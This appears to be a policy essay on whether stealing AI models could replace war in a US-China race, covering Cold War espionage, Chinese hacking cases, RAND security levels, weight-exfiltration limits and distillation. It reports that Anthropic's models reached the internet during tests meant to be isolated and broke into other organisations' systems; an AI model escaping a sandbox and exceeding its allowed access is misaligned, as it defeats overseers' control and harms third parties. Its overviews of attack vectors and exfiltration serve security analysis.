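Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. A state that controls them can hold a rival back, but stolen knowledge may help the rival manage with fewer or worse chips, as the plutonium design helped the Soviet Union manage with poor ore. Export controls and good security therefore support each other. Controls on chips may hold for longer than Groves's control of ore did, because the Soviet Union could dig for more uranium, while the advanced chip-making machines China needs have to be manufactured.

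How much of the leader's advantage a spy can steal also depends on where that advantage comes from. If progress in AI comes from a few clever ideas, a short document could be as useful as the implosion design was, but if it comes mainly from using more compute, there may be no such document to steal. Progress also involves a good deal of engineering detail, and the 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project show that spies can transfer that too.

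Spies can't easily steal judgement, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiment to try next. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, but its secrecy made this problem worse. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues about the stolen documents, so he presented their contents as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Recruiting experts would be more effective than stealing documents, and the leading country can accidentally help its rival do this. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, on unproven suspicions of disloyalty, and he went on to build China's missiles. Vetting AI researchers by their country of birth could also drive experts to a rival.

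The biggest difference between AI and the bomb is how soon a thief can use what it steals. The Soviet Union had the implosion design in 1945 but needed four more years and several hundred thousand workers to build a bomb from it. Stolen model weights are a finished product, and a thief with enough chips could run them the same day. The leading state would have little time to react after discovering such a theft.

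The risk of war also depends on how much power the winner would gain. The bomb never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, even when no other country had it, which made losing the monopoly easier to accept. Fearon expects nuclear powers to be similarly secure against a rival's AGI. If he is wrong, leaders in an AI race would have reasons to attack that Truman and Eisenhower did not have.

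The leading state in an AI race might also find it harder to tell when it had lost its lead, because a stolen model releases nothing like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test. An American aircraft picked up such dust within days of the Soviet test in 1949, and the US government soon knew that its monopoly was over.

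## Industrial espionage from the Cold War to microchips

Historians can only estimate how much time atomic spying saved the Soviet Union. Economists can say more about what East Germany gained from spying, because a database of what its spies stole from Western industry survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In recent decades China has been the main suspect in industrial espionage cases, and courts have tested some of the accusations. The Soviet, East German and Chinese cases show what a country that is behind can gain by stealing and how its victims respond.

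### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, the source's code name and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to test whether theft helped East German industry catch up with West Germany's.

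Glitz and Meyersson explain their method at length in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. They matched common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, so that an item tagged "microcomputer" counted towards electronics. About 152,000 items fitted at least one sector, and two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then checked whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more over the next three years in sectors that had received more stolen information. Productivity means how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for the size of the existing gap and for each country's patents, a rough measure of its own research.

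The gap did narrow more in those sectors. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at about 10 billion euros a year. But East German industry was still only about 35% as productive as West Germany's in 1989, by the figures in the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper. The 13.3% estimate implies that it would have been about 30% as productive without the theft.

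Stolen information could appear to help only because spies find more to steal in fast-changing industries. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, which they think was often because of retirement or a lost job. The estimated benefit of espionage was larger with this method. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the 2017 version of their paper implied a loss of only about 6% without spying, less than half the published figure.

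Most of what the Stasi collected was probably useless. Its staff graded about 40% of the items and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect per item. The grades were still an unreliable guide, because items graded low also seemed to help more than those graded average. Sectors already close to the West German level gained the most, presumably because their engineers knew how to use what they received. China's AI companies are fairly close behind the American ones, so they too could probably use much of what China stole.

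### Why East Germany never took the lead

Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. The fall in patents could exaggerate this effect, because a firm that copies a foreign product may have nothing to patent, even if its engineers work as hard as before. But the historian Kristie Macrakis had reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. She argues in *Science and the Stasi* (2009) that copying makes it very hard to become a world leader, especially in a field that moves as fast as computing.

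Evidence from electronics supports her view. The sector was the Stasi's main target, yet West Germany's productivity advantage in it grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the advantage would have reached 562% without espionage, so theft slowed East Germany's relative decline but did not stop it.

In November 1986 the head of the state company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. A source code-named "Joker" obtained the technology in September 1988. By then Japanese companies were mass-producing such chips, and East Germany never made them in large numbers. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

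The Soviet Union had a similar experience with Ryad, a family of computers that it decided in the 1960s to base on IBM's System/360. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reports that the Soviets hoped to save time and money, but the project fell at least three years behind schedule. *Time* wrote that KGB agents had "evidently" taken a 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. The machines helped the Soviets less than IBM's technical information, some of which anyone could obtain.

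Once the Soviet bloc had adopted IBM's design, it had to keep its later computers compatible with that design, and it could copy each new generation only after IBM had developed it. The CIA estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and expected the gap to grow. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years for internal memory to more than ten for some magnetic storage.

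Copying did not create the Soviet lag in computing. According to the CIA's 1985 report *Soviet RYAD Computers*, the country was already far behind in the mid-1960s and would have done even worse without Western technology. The report also attributes the lag to officials who feared that computers would weaken the state's control of information. Copying was probably sensible for a country in this position, but it gave the Soviets no way to overtake the Americans.

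### Chinese hackers and Western aircraft

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report identifying a hacking group it called APT1 as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. The report said the hackers had taken hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organisations since 2006 and had kept access to one victim for nearly five years. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Mandiant had a commercial interest in the subject, but Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, called the findings "essentially correct", as FireEye notes in *Redline Drawn* (2016), published after it bought Mandiant.

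American prosecutors charged five officers from the unit in May 2014 with hacking six organisations, including Westinghouse and US Steel. None of the officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. Courts have decided at least part of the cases in the next table.

| Target | Allegation | What a court has established |
|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft | Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers in China steal data on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters | Su pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with the hackers |
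| Airliner engines | A Chinese intelligence bureau hacked Western manufacturers between 2010 and 2015 | A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the bureau, in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal engine secrets; the alleged hackers have not stood trial |
| Micron's memory chips | The Taiwanese company UMC took Micron's secrets to help Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese firm | UMC pleaded guilty in 2020; a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 |
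| Software from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines | Former employees took its code to XTAL, a start-up in California | A jury found against XTAL in 2018, and the court awarded ASML $845 million the next year |
| Samsung's memory chips | A former manager passed manufacturing secrets to the Chinese firm CXMT | A court in Seoul sentenced him to seven years in prison in 2025 |

Su's guilty plea shows that he took part in the theft, but not that China used the files to build an aircraft. The close resemblance between China's Y-20 transport plane and the C-17 doesn't prove it either, because planes that do the same job often look alike.

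The engine case concerns the C919, China's competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. According to the 2018 indictment of the alleged hackers, a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop an engine like the one they targeted. The security firm CrowdStrike later linked the hacking to the C919. But when the plane entered service in 2023, it used engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran. China still depended on the companies it was accused of stealing from, and Washington suspended sales of the engines for several weeks during a trade dispute in 2025.

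### What theft did to the victims

Most of the chip cases involved employees who took secrets to new jobs, rather than hackers. It is also often unclear whether a government was behind the theft. ASML's chief executive rejected the idea that his company was the victim of a national conspiracy, and XTAL's customers included South Korea's Samsung. Counting every such case as Chinese state espionage would overstate how much the Chinese state steals.

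*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from firms, mostly American, and attributes 79% of the attempts to China. Chip companies were the most frequent targets. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue fell by about 40% within five years compared with other firms in its industry. Its research spending fell by a similar amount, though that estimate is less certain.

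In 38 cases the thief failed, and the targeted firms suffered no such decline. This suggests that the theft itself did the damage. Alternatively, badly run firms may both protect their secrets poorly and lose business for other reasons, although Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences between the two groups beforehand. They could study only publicly known thefts, which may have been unusually serious.

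If these estimates are roughly right, theft can slow the leader even though the leader keeps its technology. A company that loses sales to an imitator has less money for research. The effect would probably be weaker in a state-run AI race, because a government laboratory doesn't rely on sales and might get more money after a theft. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, so theft may hurt the victim a great deal without helping the thief much.

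The victims also changed surprisingly little. They did not hire fewer Chinese scientists with advanced degrees, leave the Chinese market or cut back their research with foreign inventors.

### The promise to stop hacking for profit

The American government responded to the hacking of its companies mainly with legal and economic pressure. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and by September his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

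Xi Jinping came to Washington later that month, and he and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property to help its companies compete. Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, report that Obama still threatened sanctions against hackers who continued.

The following June, FireEye published its analysis of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It had found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

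The agreement can't explain most of this fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye gives several other explanations. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officials from using state resources for private business. Mandiant and others had exposed many of the hackers' methods. The indictment of the five officers also came just before the decline began, and the threat of sanctions may have prolonged the decline.

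The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could see only activity on networks it monitored or investigated, and a critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* said the sample was small. Some groups switched to targets in other countries, including one that stopped attacking organisations in the United States but went on to break into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

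The lull did not last, whatever its cause. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of the group APT10 with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had broken its promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which Washington justified partly by citing Chinese theft.

The lull is a small test of whether theft replaces force. If theft does replace force, a sharp fall in theft should have made China readier to use force against the United States. There is no sign that this happened. But the risk of war over commercial secrets was already tiny, so even a large proportional increase would have been impossible to see.

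Such an agreement might not apply to a state-run AI race. The promise, as Conventus Law (2015) quotes it, covered theft intended to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". A government that stole a model for its own national security project could claim to have kept its word. American officials accepted this distinction. In 2015 they discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had copied government records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

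### Hacking for a vaccine

The COVID-19 pandemic gave governments a more urgent reason to steal. In July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused a group linked to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research, which Russia denied. A few days later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with more than ten years of hacking, some of it for the Ministry of State Security. The men allegedly looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that the men had obtained any vaccine research, and neither man has stood trial.

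In July, the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, partly over alleged theft of intellectual property, and China closed an American consulate in return. In November, Microsoft reported that Russian and North Korean hackers had targeted seven companies working on vaccines and treatments, and that most of the attempts had failed. Nobody seriously proposed a military response to the alleged theft or the hacking.

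Thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day, so the stakes were high. But the winner's vaccine did no harm to a country that came second in the race, which could buy doses or develop its own. By the end of 2020 China had a vaccine that used a much older method than the American mRNA vaccines, and it did not approve an mRNA vaccine of its own until March 2023. Its hackers had either failed to get what they wanted or found that stolen research was not enough to make an mRNA vaccine quickly.

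### Whether stolen plans are enough

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli think stolen information is worth much less than most people assume. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought* and challenge British superiority at sea. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighter jets, despite far better opportunities to steal the plans.

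According to an article in War on the Rocks, a modern aircraft can fail because of any one of a huge number of small faults. The article cites a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software, and a jet has millions of lines. Engineers learn to find and fix such problems by working on large projects for years. A thief can learn from stolen plans what the engineers decided, but seldom why they rejected the alternatives.

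They challenge warnings from officials such as Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, whom they quote in The Washington Post as fearing "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019). An article in China-US Focus makes the opposing case that imitation lets China spend less than the United States and produce new equipment faster and in larger numbers. It says China could eventually overtake the American military this way, but warns that countries that start behind can fail to catch up.

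A copy doesn't have to be as good as the original to matter. If China can build three slightly worse aircraft for every American one, it may not need to match the best American fighter. Since 2019, China has also replaced the Russian engines in its J-20 stealth fighter with its own, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new types of tailless combat aircraft in flight. These advances weaken the claim that China can't catch up, but not the claim that theft is a poor way to catch up, because China has also spent heavily on its own engineers and factories.

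The point about software defects is less convincing when a thief can copy the finished program, because the owner has already fixed many of the defects. A stolen AI model needs only suitable chips to run, whereas a jet's software is of little use without the jet. To train a better model, however, the thief would need the kind of experience that Gilli and Gilli say can't be stolen.

### Were the stakes ever high enough?

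Victims responded to all these thefts with prosecutions, fines, sanctions, closed consulates and trade restrictions. Some punishments were severe. The United States cut Fujian Jinhua off from American chip-making equipment in October 2018, more than five years before the court acquitted it. But no victim used military force. If Kao and Tadepalli's estimates are right, governments have put up with a good deal of economic damage without considering war.

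This suggests that stealing AI technology from private companies would be fairly safe for the thief, at least while the victim saw it as a commercial loss. But it doesn't show that theft prevented a war. China would not have bombed General Electric if it had failed to steal the plans for an engine. By Powell's rule, an attack is worthwhile only if it prevents a shift in power large enough to outweigh the losses from war, and no memory chip or airliner engine would shift power nearly that much.

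Some strategists expect a lagging state to attack when it has failed to steal a technology it considers decisive. Computers came closer to this situation, because Soviet commanders believed that the future of warfare depended on them. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. His country had copied American computers for more than 15 years and was still well behind, so he could see that theft had failed.

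The Soviet Union did not attack. Ogarkov wanted economic reform, and two years later a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to attempt it. The failure of theft did not lead to war, which suggests that theft had not been what kept the peace. Soviet leaders still had thousands of nuclear weapons to protect them and good reason to fear those of the United States. They also had time, because the American lead in computers had built up over decades. A lagging government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months would not have time for economic reform and might not trust its missiles to protect it.

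## How easily AI could be stolen and what a thief would gain

A lagging government with only months to act would have to judge whether its spies could steal the leader's best model in time, and whether a copy would close the gap. The leading American developers probably can't yet keep out a determined state, but how much a copy would help the thief is much less certain.

### What RAND's security levels measure

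The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how somemight steal a model and what it would take to stop them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. The researchers identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

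The attack vectors fall into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: exploiting flawed software, obtaining passwords, defeating the system that controls access, and finding a copy or an entrance with weaker protection. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and recruiting or coercing people. Strong defenses against one group don't make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with secure software can still have its model stolen by a bribed engineer.

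The 38 also include armed break-ins and military takeovers. A state could therefore use force to acquire AI as well as to deny it to a rival, though it is hard to imagine one seizing a data centre in another nuclear-armed state.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
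| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, which can each run over 100 a year | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which those powers give top priority | Eight |

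In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its experts agreed only on the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they know of never become public, so the published record probably understates states' capabilities.

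A state can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one success. That would have prevented the war in the worked example on bargaining, where the lagging state attacked only if its chance of theft was below 20%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a company that discovers one intrusion will tighten its defences before the next.

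### How well the leading firms protect their models

The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 relied on two unnamed people. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. But the companies' own publications make the report believable.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3, although Anthropic uses its own scale. It also said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

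Anthropic's safety policy has since become more ambitious. The revised version requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This doesn't show that Anthropic has reached SL4.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI keeps its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, and lets employees see only the projects they have clearance for. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, would have critical hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI then set out to strengthen the encryption of the model's weights.

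Only an outside audit could show how well these measures work, and there is some reason for doubt. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the internet during tests meant to be isolated, and had broken into other organisations' systems. The earliest breach dated from April, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Nobody stole a model, but spies look for this kind of mistake, and it went unnoticed for about three months.

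The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, above every technical measure. This suggests that they don't expect defences alone to keep states out.

### What the size of a model means for its defence

Model weights take up much more space than most secrets, and defenders can use this. A model with one trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight. The table shows how long it would take to copy such a model at different speeds.

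| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | Nearly 4 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 3 years |

Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network, however they broke in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the intruder.

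The limit has to be stricter the longer an intruder might stay hidden. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and at one megabyte a second an intruder could take a terabyte in 12 days. To make that take a year, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second. An English word takes up about six bytes, so this would allow roughly 5,300 words a second, enough for about 530 people to receive ten words a second each.

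Such a limit might suit an unreleased model that only a few hundred researchers use, but it could not work for a popular product. Sending ten words a second to each of a million customers would take about 60 megabytes of outgoing data a second, and a thief who used only 1% of that capacity could take the whole model in 19 days. Releasing a model also makes it easier to steal because, according to *CloakLM* (2026), companies often serve customers from rented chips in many places, while they train models on clusters they control more tightly.

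RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Each side may be right about a different kind of model.

Companies can set tighter limits on outgoing data if they keep data-heavy programs, such as AI agents doing research, inside the protected area. They can also compress their answers to customers, because text generally compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the strongest model behind a strict limit and letting it send only short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer.

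A limit on network traffic wouldn't stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building. It also wouldn't protect a short description of a new training method, which a thief could send out in under a second at any speed in the table.

### What a copy is worth

*CloakLM* claims that a competitor with a stolen model could offer it to customers at negligible extra cost, and that the original developer would lose its advantage entirely. Dave Banerjee disagrees in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, arguing that a state with few chips could not match OpenAI's prices and that the victim could respond by releasing its best model. Banerjee's post is short and offers no data, but he is probably right that the thief wouldn't make much money. But a government in an AI race would care more about power than sales.

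A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could have had without stealing. Banerjee also thinks stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October 2026, by the figures in the opening section, so a stolen model would have had some value. But Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open-weight models were often worryingly capable at simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, though they trailed the best closed models.

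That difference is greatest for unreleased models that speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast, and thinks a lagging country that stole it might even overtake the leader.

Anthropic has at least one model of the kind he has in mind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Model 2 scored 62.8% in a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8% and 50.3%. Model 2 did clearly better, but the scores don't measure how much it would speed up a laboratory's research.

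A thief could also retrain a stolen model to remove the restrictions that its developer places on customers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A state that stole such a model to catch up could also use it to steal the next one or sabotage the developer's data centres.

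### Chips and ageing

Running a single copy takes few chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). China has plenty of chips for this, and could quickly use a stolen model for a few important tasks such as hacking.

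Using the model to speed up research takes far more compute. If an American laboratory ran 160,000 copies as research assistants, a Chinese laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute could run 10,000, and both would also need chips for the experiments the copies proposed. Running 10,000 copies might be enough if progress depended on a few good ideas, but if it depended on testing thousands of ideas, the Chinese laboratory would soon fall behind again.

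A thief can use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and warns that it would help China get around export controls. The smaller models would usually be less capable, so they would probably work better for routine tasks than for frontier research.

A stolen copy also goes out of date. In the summer of 2026 Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that China would have its own equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year or early 2027. If he was right, stealing Mythos then would have saved China five to eight months.

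### Know-how outside the files

A state that could train its own successor to the stolen model would not have to keep stealing. Banerjee argues that the weights would help only to a limited extent, because they reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developers trained it. The thief could learn more if the company had trained the model on internal documents, because it could ask the model about them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too.

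*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how companies could protect their algorithmic know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Some AI techniques fit into a few lines of code, and can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at someone's screen. According to the full RAND report, algorithmic insights are harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across so many people and documents.

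The main defence is to divide the work so that few employees know a complete method. At the highest levels of security, a company might have to isolate its buildings, vet its staff intensively and restrict their travel. Researchers who can't talk freely to one another will probably make slower progress, as Soviet physicists did when Kurchatov had to hide the source of his information from them. The leader in the race might therefore give up some speed to keep its methods secret, which would help its rival even if the rival stole nothing.

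### How distillation works

RAND counts distillation as an attack vector, although it requires no break-in. The method has five steps.

1. A developer collects questions in areas where it wants its model to improve, such as programming.
2. It puts them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, such as code that doesn't run.
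4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the saved answers one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

In the fourth step, the error for each token is usually measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose. If p is 20%, the error is about 1.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, which falls to about 0.2 if p rises to 80%. After many repetitions, the student tends to produce answers similar to the teacher's, even to questions it has not seen before.

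A customer usually sees only the tokens that the teacher model produced. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see the probability it assigned to every alternative token, which gives the student model more information to train on. Stealing the weights therefore makes distillation more effective, and the owner can no longer cut off the supply of answers.

A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about six gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the model in the copying example. They would cost less than $7,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, and about $130,000 at 20 times that price. By comparison, RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. The developer still has to pay to train the student model, and needs a fairly capable model to start with.

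| | Stealing weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A break-in or an insider | An account with the developer |
| Data to move | About a terabyte | A few gigabytes |
| Main expense | Spies and hackers, then chips to run the copy | Answers, then chips to train the student |
| Models within reach | Any, including unreleased ones | Only those that answer outsiders' questions |
| Result | An exact copy that the thief can modify | A model that is usually weaker than the teacher |
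| Likely response if caught | Tighter security, sanctions or retaliation | Closed accounts and restrictions on access |

Distillation is cheaper and safer than theft, so a lagging state has good reason to try it first. If distillation already halves the American lead, as the estimate in the opening section suggests, stealing the weights of a released model would add less than it seems. Of the two methods, only theft could obtain an unreleased model's capabilities, because outsiders can't query a model that only the developer's staff can use. If American companies kept more of their best models to themselves, China would learn less from distillation and have more to gain from theft.

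### Whether a copy would arrive in time

Copying the files could be one of the quickest parts of a theft. Spies first have to learn that a model exists and find a way in, and engineers then have to get the copy running and put it to use. The theft saves time only if all this is faster than building an equally good model. If it takes three months and the lagging state could have built its own in seven, the state saves four months.

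Once AI speeds up research, a delay in stealing a model leaves the thief further behind. Suppose, as in Banerjee's example, that the leader's new model makes its research five times as fast. In three months the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 15, so a copy that took three months to steal would be that far out of date.

The thief's own research would also have to speed up. The next table assumes that the copy arrives immediately and closes a seven-month gap. These assumptions favor the thief, which would still lack much of the leader's know-how.

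| Speed of the lagging state's research | Gap after six months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Five times as fast, like the leader's | 0 |
| Three times as fast | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 18 |
| No faster, despite the copy | 24 |
| No faster, and no copy | 31 |

If a chip shortage meant the stolen copy only doubled the thief's speed, the thief would be much better off than without it but would still fall behind quickly. Suppose a 24-month gap would give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader would reach that gap in a little over four months without the theft and in eight months with it. The theft would therefore postpone the danger by less than four months, and a government that was ready to attack might only delay its decision.

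Theft would do more to remove a lagging state's reason for attacking if that state could break in repeatedly and had enough chips, or if the leader needed years to turn better AI into military power. But security is likely to improve as the models become more dangerous, particularly if governments take over the projects. The lagging state may then be able to steal the models that matter least to its survival but not the one it fears. More capable hacking tools could offset these improvements, and nobody yet knows whether hacking or security will improve faster.

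In a slow race, distillation and open-weight models would keep the lagging state fairly close to the leader even without theft. In a fast race, theft could replace an attack only if the lagging state already had access to the leader's systems and enough chips to run the stolen model.

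## Theft and attack in AI so far, 2023 to 2026

Hackers, employees and customers have all taken technology from American AI developers in recent years, and some of them had ties to China. There is no public evidence that either the United States or China has sabotaged or attacked the other's AI projects. The table separates established facts from allegations and unknowns.

| Kind of act | Established | Alleged or unknown |
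|---|---|---|
| Hacking of AI developers | An intruder got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 | Whether any state has copied a leading model's weights |
| Theft by employees | A Google engineer stole AI trade secrets | Whether he meant to help the Chinese government |
| Distillation | American developers report millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts | How much Chinese models gained, and whether Beijing directed it |
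| Chip smuggling | Smugglers have pleaded guilty in American courts | How many chips reached China, and whether its spies were involved |
| Sabotage | No public case between the two countries | Whether any sabotage has gone unnoticed |
| Physical attack | Drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026, during the war with Iran | Whether AI had anything to do with the choice of target |

### Break-ins and leaks

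In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. The executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked this.

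The breach stayed secret for more than a year, and might have stayed secret for good if nobody had talked to a newspaper.

States have tried to hack into AI companies. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter had been trying to get into the company since at least 2024. The group sent employees emails designed to trick them into opening malicious files. In September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including models and source code. According to CNN, Google found a range of motives, including extortion and stealing computing power, so not all of these hackers were working for a government.

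When the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to AI companies about the security of their models on 30 September 2026, Reuters noted that few thefts of model weights were known. The best-known losses were leaks. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

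Some people in the industry think the truth is much worse. Mahmood cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes employees of American developers joking that their company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because spies could see everything it did. Insiders also reportedly believe that states regularly steal the weights of the best models. They may be right, but they offered no case that an outsider could check.

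The performance of Chinese models doesn't show whether China has stolen American ones. Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind the best American models, which they could have matched at once with stolen copies. But a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it for its own use, since releasing it would alert the owner.

### The engineer who took Google's files

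The clearest case of AI theft involved an employee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account and continued for about a year. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of the material. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, it included information on Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

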